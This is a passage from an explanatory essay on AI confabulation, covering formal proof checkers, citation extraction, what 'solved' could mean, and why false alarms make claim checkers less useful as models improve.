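In many systems that use a database, a language model turns the user's question into a query. If a hospital manager asks how many patients came in last year, the model might write a query that counts visits instead. The database would then return a real figure that doesn't answer the question. Still, Xu and colleagues accept that their inevitability theorem about individual models does not apply when a model gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples. Their proof depends on defining the correct answers to contradict the model's, which isn't possible if the model can look them up.

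Proof checkers such as Lean, which is widely used in mathematics, test every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a language model suggests a bad proof, the checker will reject it. But someone first has to translate the problem into the formal language. If the translation of a theorem about positive whole numbers leaves out a condition, the proof may be valid but prove something else. Most of what people ask a chatbot, such as what a patient told a doctor, has no formal version to check.

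Quotations are easier to use in ordinary writing. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, extracts the quoted text from the documents a developer supplies, so the passage it points to always exists. That prevents false quotations like those in the *Farris* briefs, as long as the user keeps the extracted text. But a tool can still quote the losing side's argument as the court's view.

Copied text can also be true but irrelevant. One of Mulakkayala and colleagues' repairs replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's "classy and casual" ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was fully supported but did not describe the ambiance.

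### What would count as solved

If "solved" means no errors at all, confabulation can be solved in a program that may decline to answer, as the database and calculator show, but not in one that must answer every question. For systems in between, a promise of zero errors means little unless it specifies which questions the system will answer. Testing can't establish that a system makes no errors, because a rare error may not turn up in the test.

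A more practical standard is an error rate below that of careful people. Whether models already meet it depends on the task. All the AI products in the Vals AI test of legal research did better than the lawyers, but people were far better than any model at noticing a missing part in a photograph. The comparison also depends on how much time people get. The students who checked HalluHard's judge needed around ten hours for about 120 claims, and few people would take that much care over an ordinary search.

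An average error rate also doesn't show what kinds of errors occur. An AI scribe might make fewer mistakes per note than a tired doctor but still record an examination that never took place, which a doctor who was in the room would be unlikely to do. If thousands of clinics use the same scribe, they may all get the same kind of false entry.

The remaining standard allows errors as long as the system always flags them. This would suit scientists who want a model's untested ideas and readers who are willing to check a doubtful sentence. But a system could meet this standard by flagging every statement, so false alarms have to count against the system too.

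False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. The claim checker in the repair study caught 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. Suppose it had the same rates on an answer with 100 claims, five of them unsupported. It would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about 26, so roughly six in seven warnings would be false. Readers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A very accurate model therefore needs a much more accurate checker than a model that makes many errors.

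In some uses, a system can show the evidence for a claim instead of estimating whether the claim is doubtful. An AI medical scribe could link every sentence of a note to the moment in the recording it came from. If the scribe made up "No masses found," nothing in the recording would support it. The doctor would notice a missing link at once, but would have to listen to the recording to catch a link to the wrong part of the conversation.
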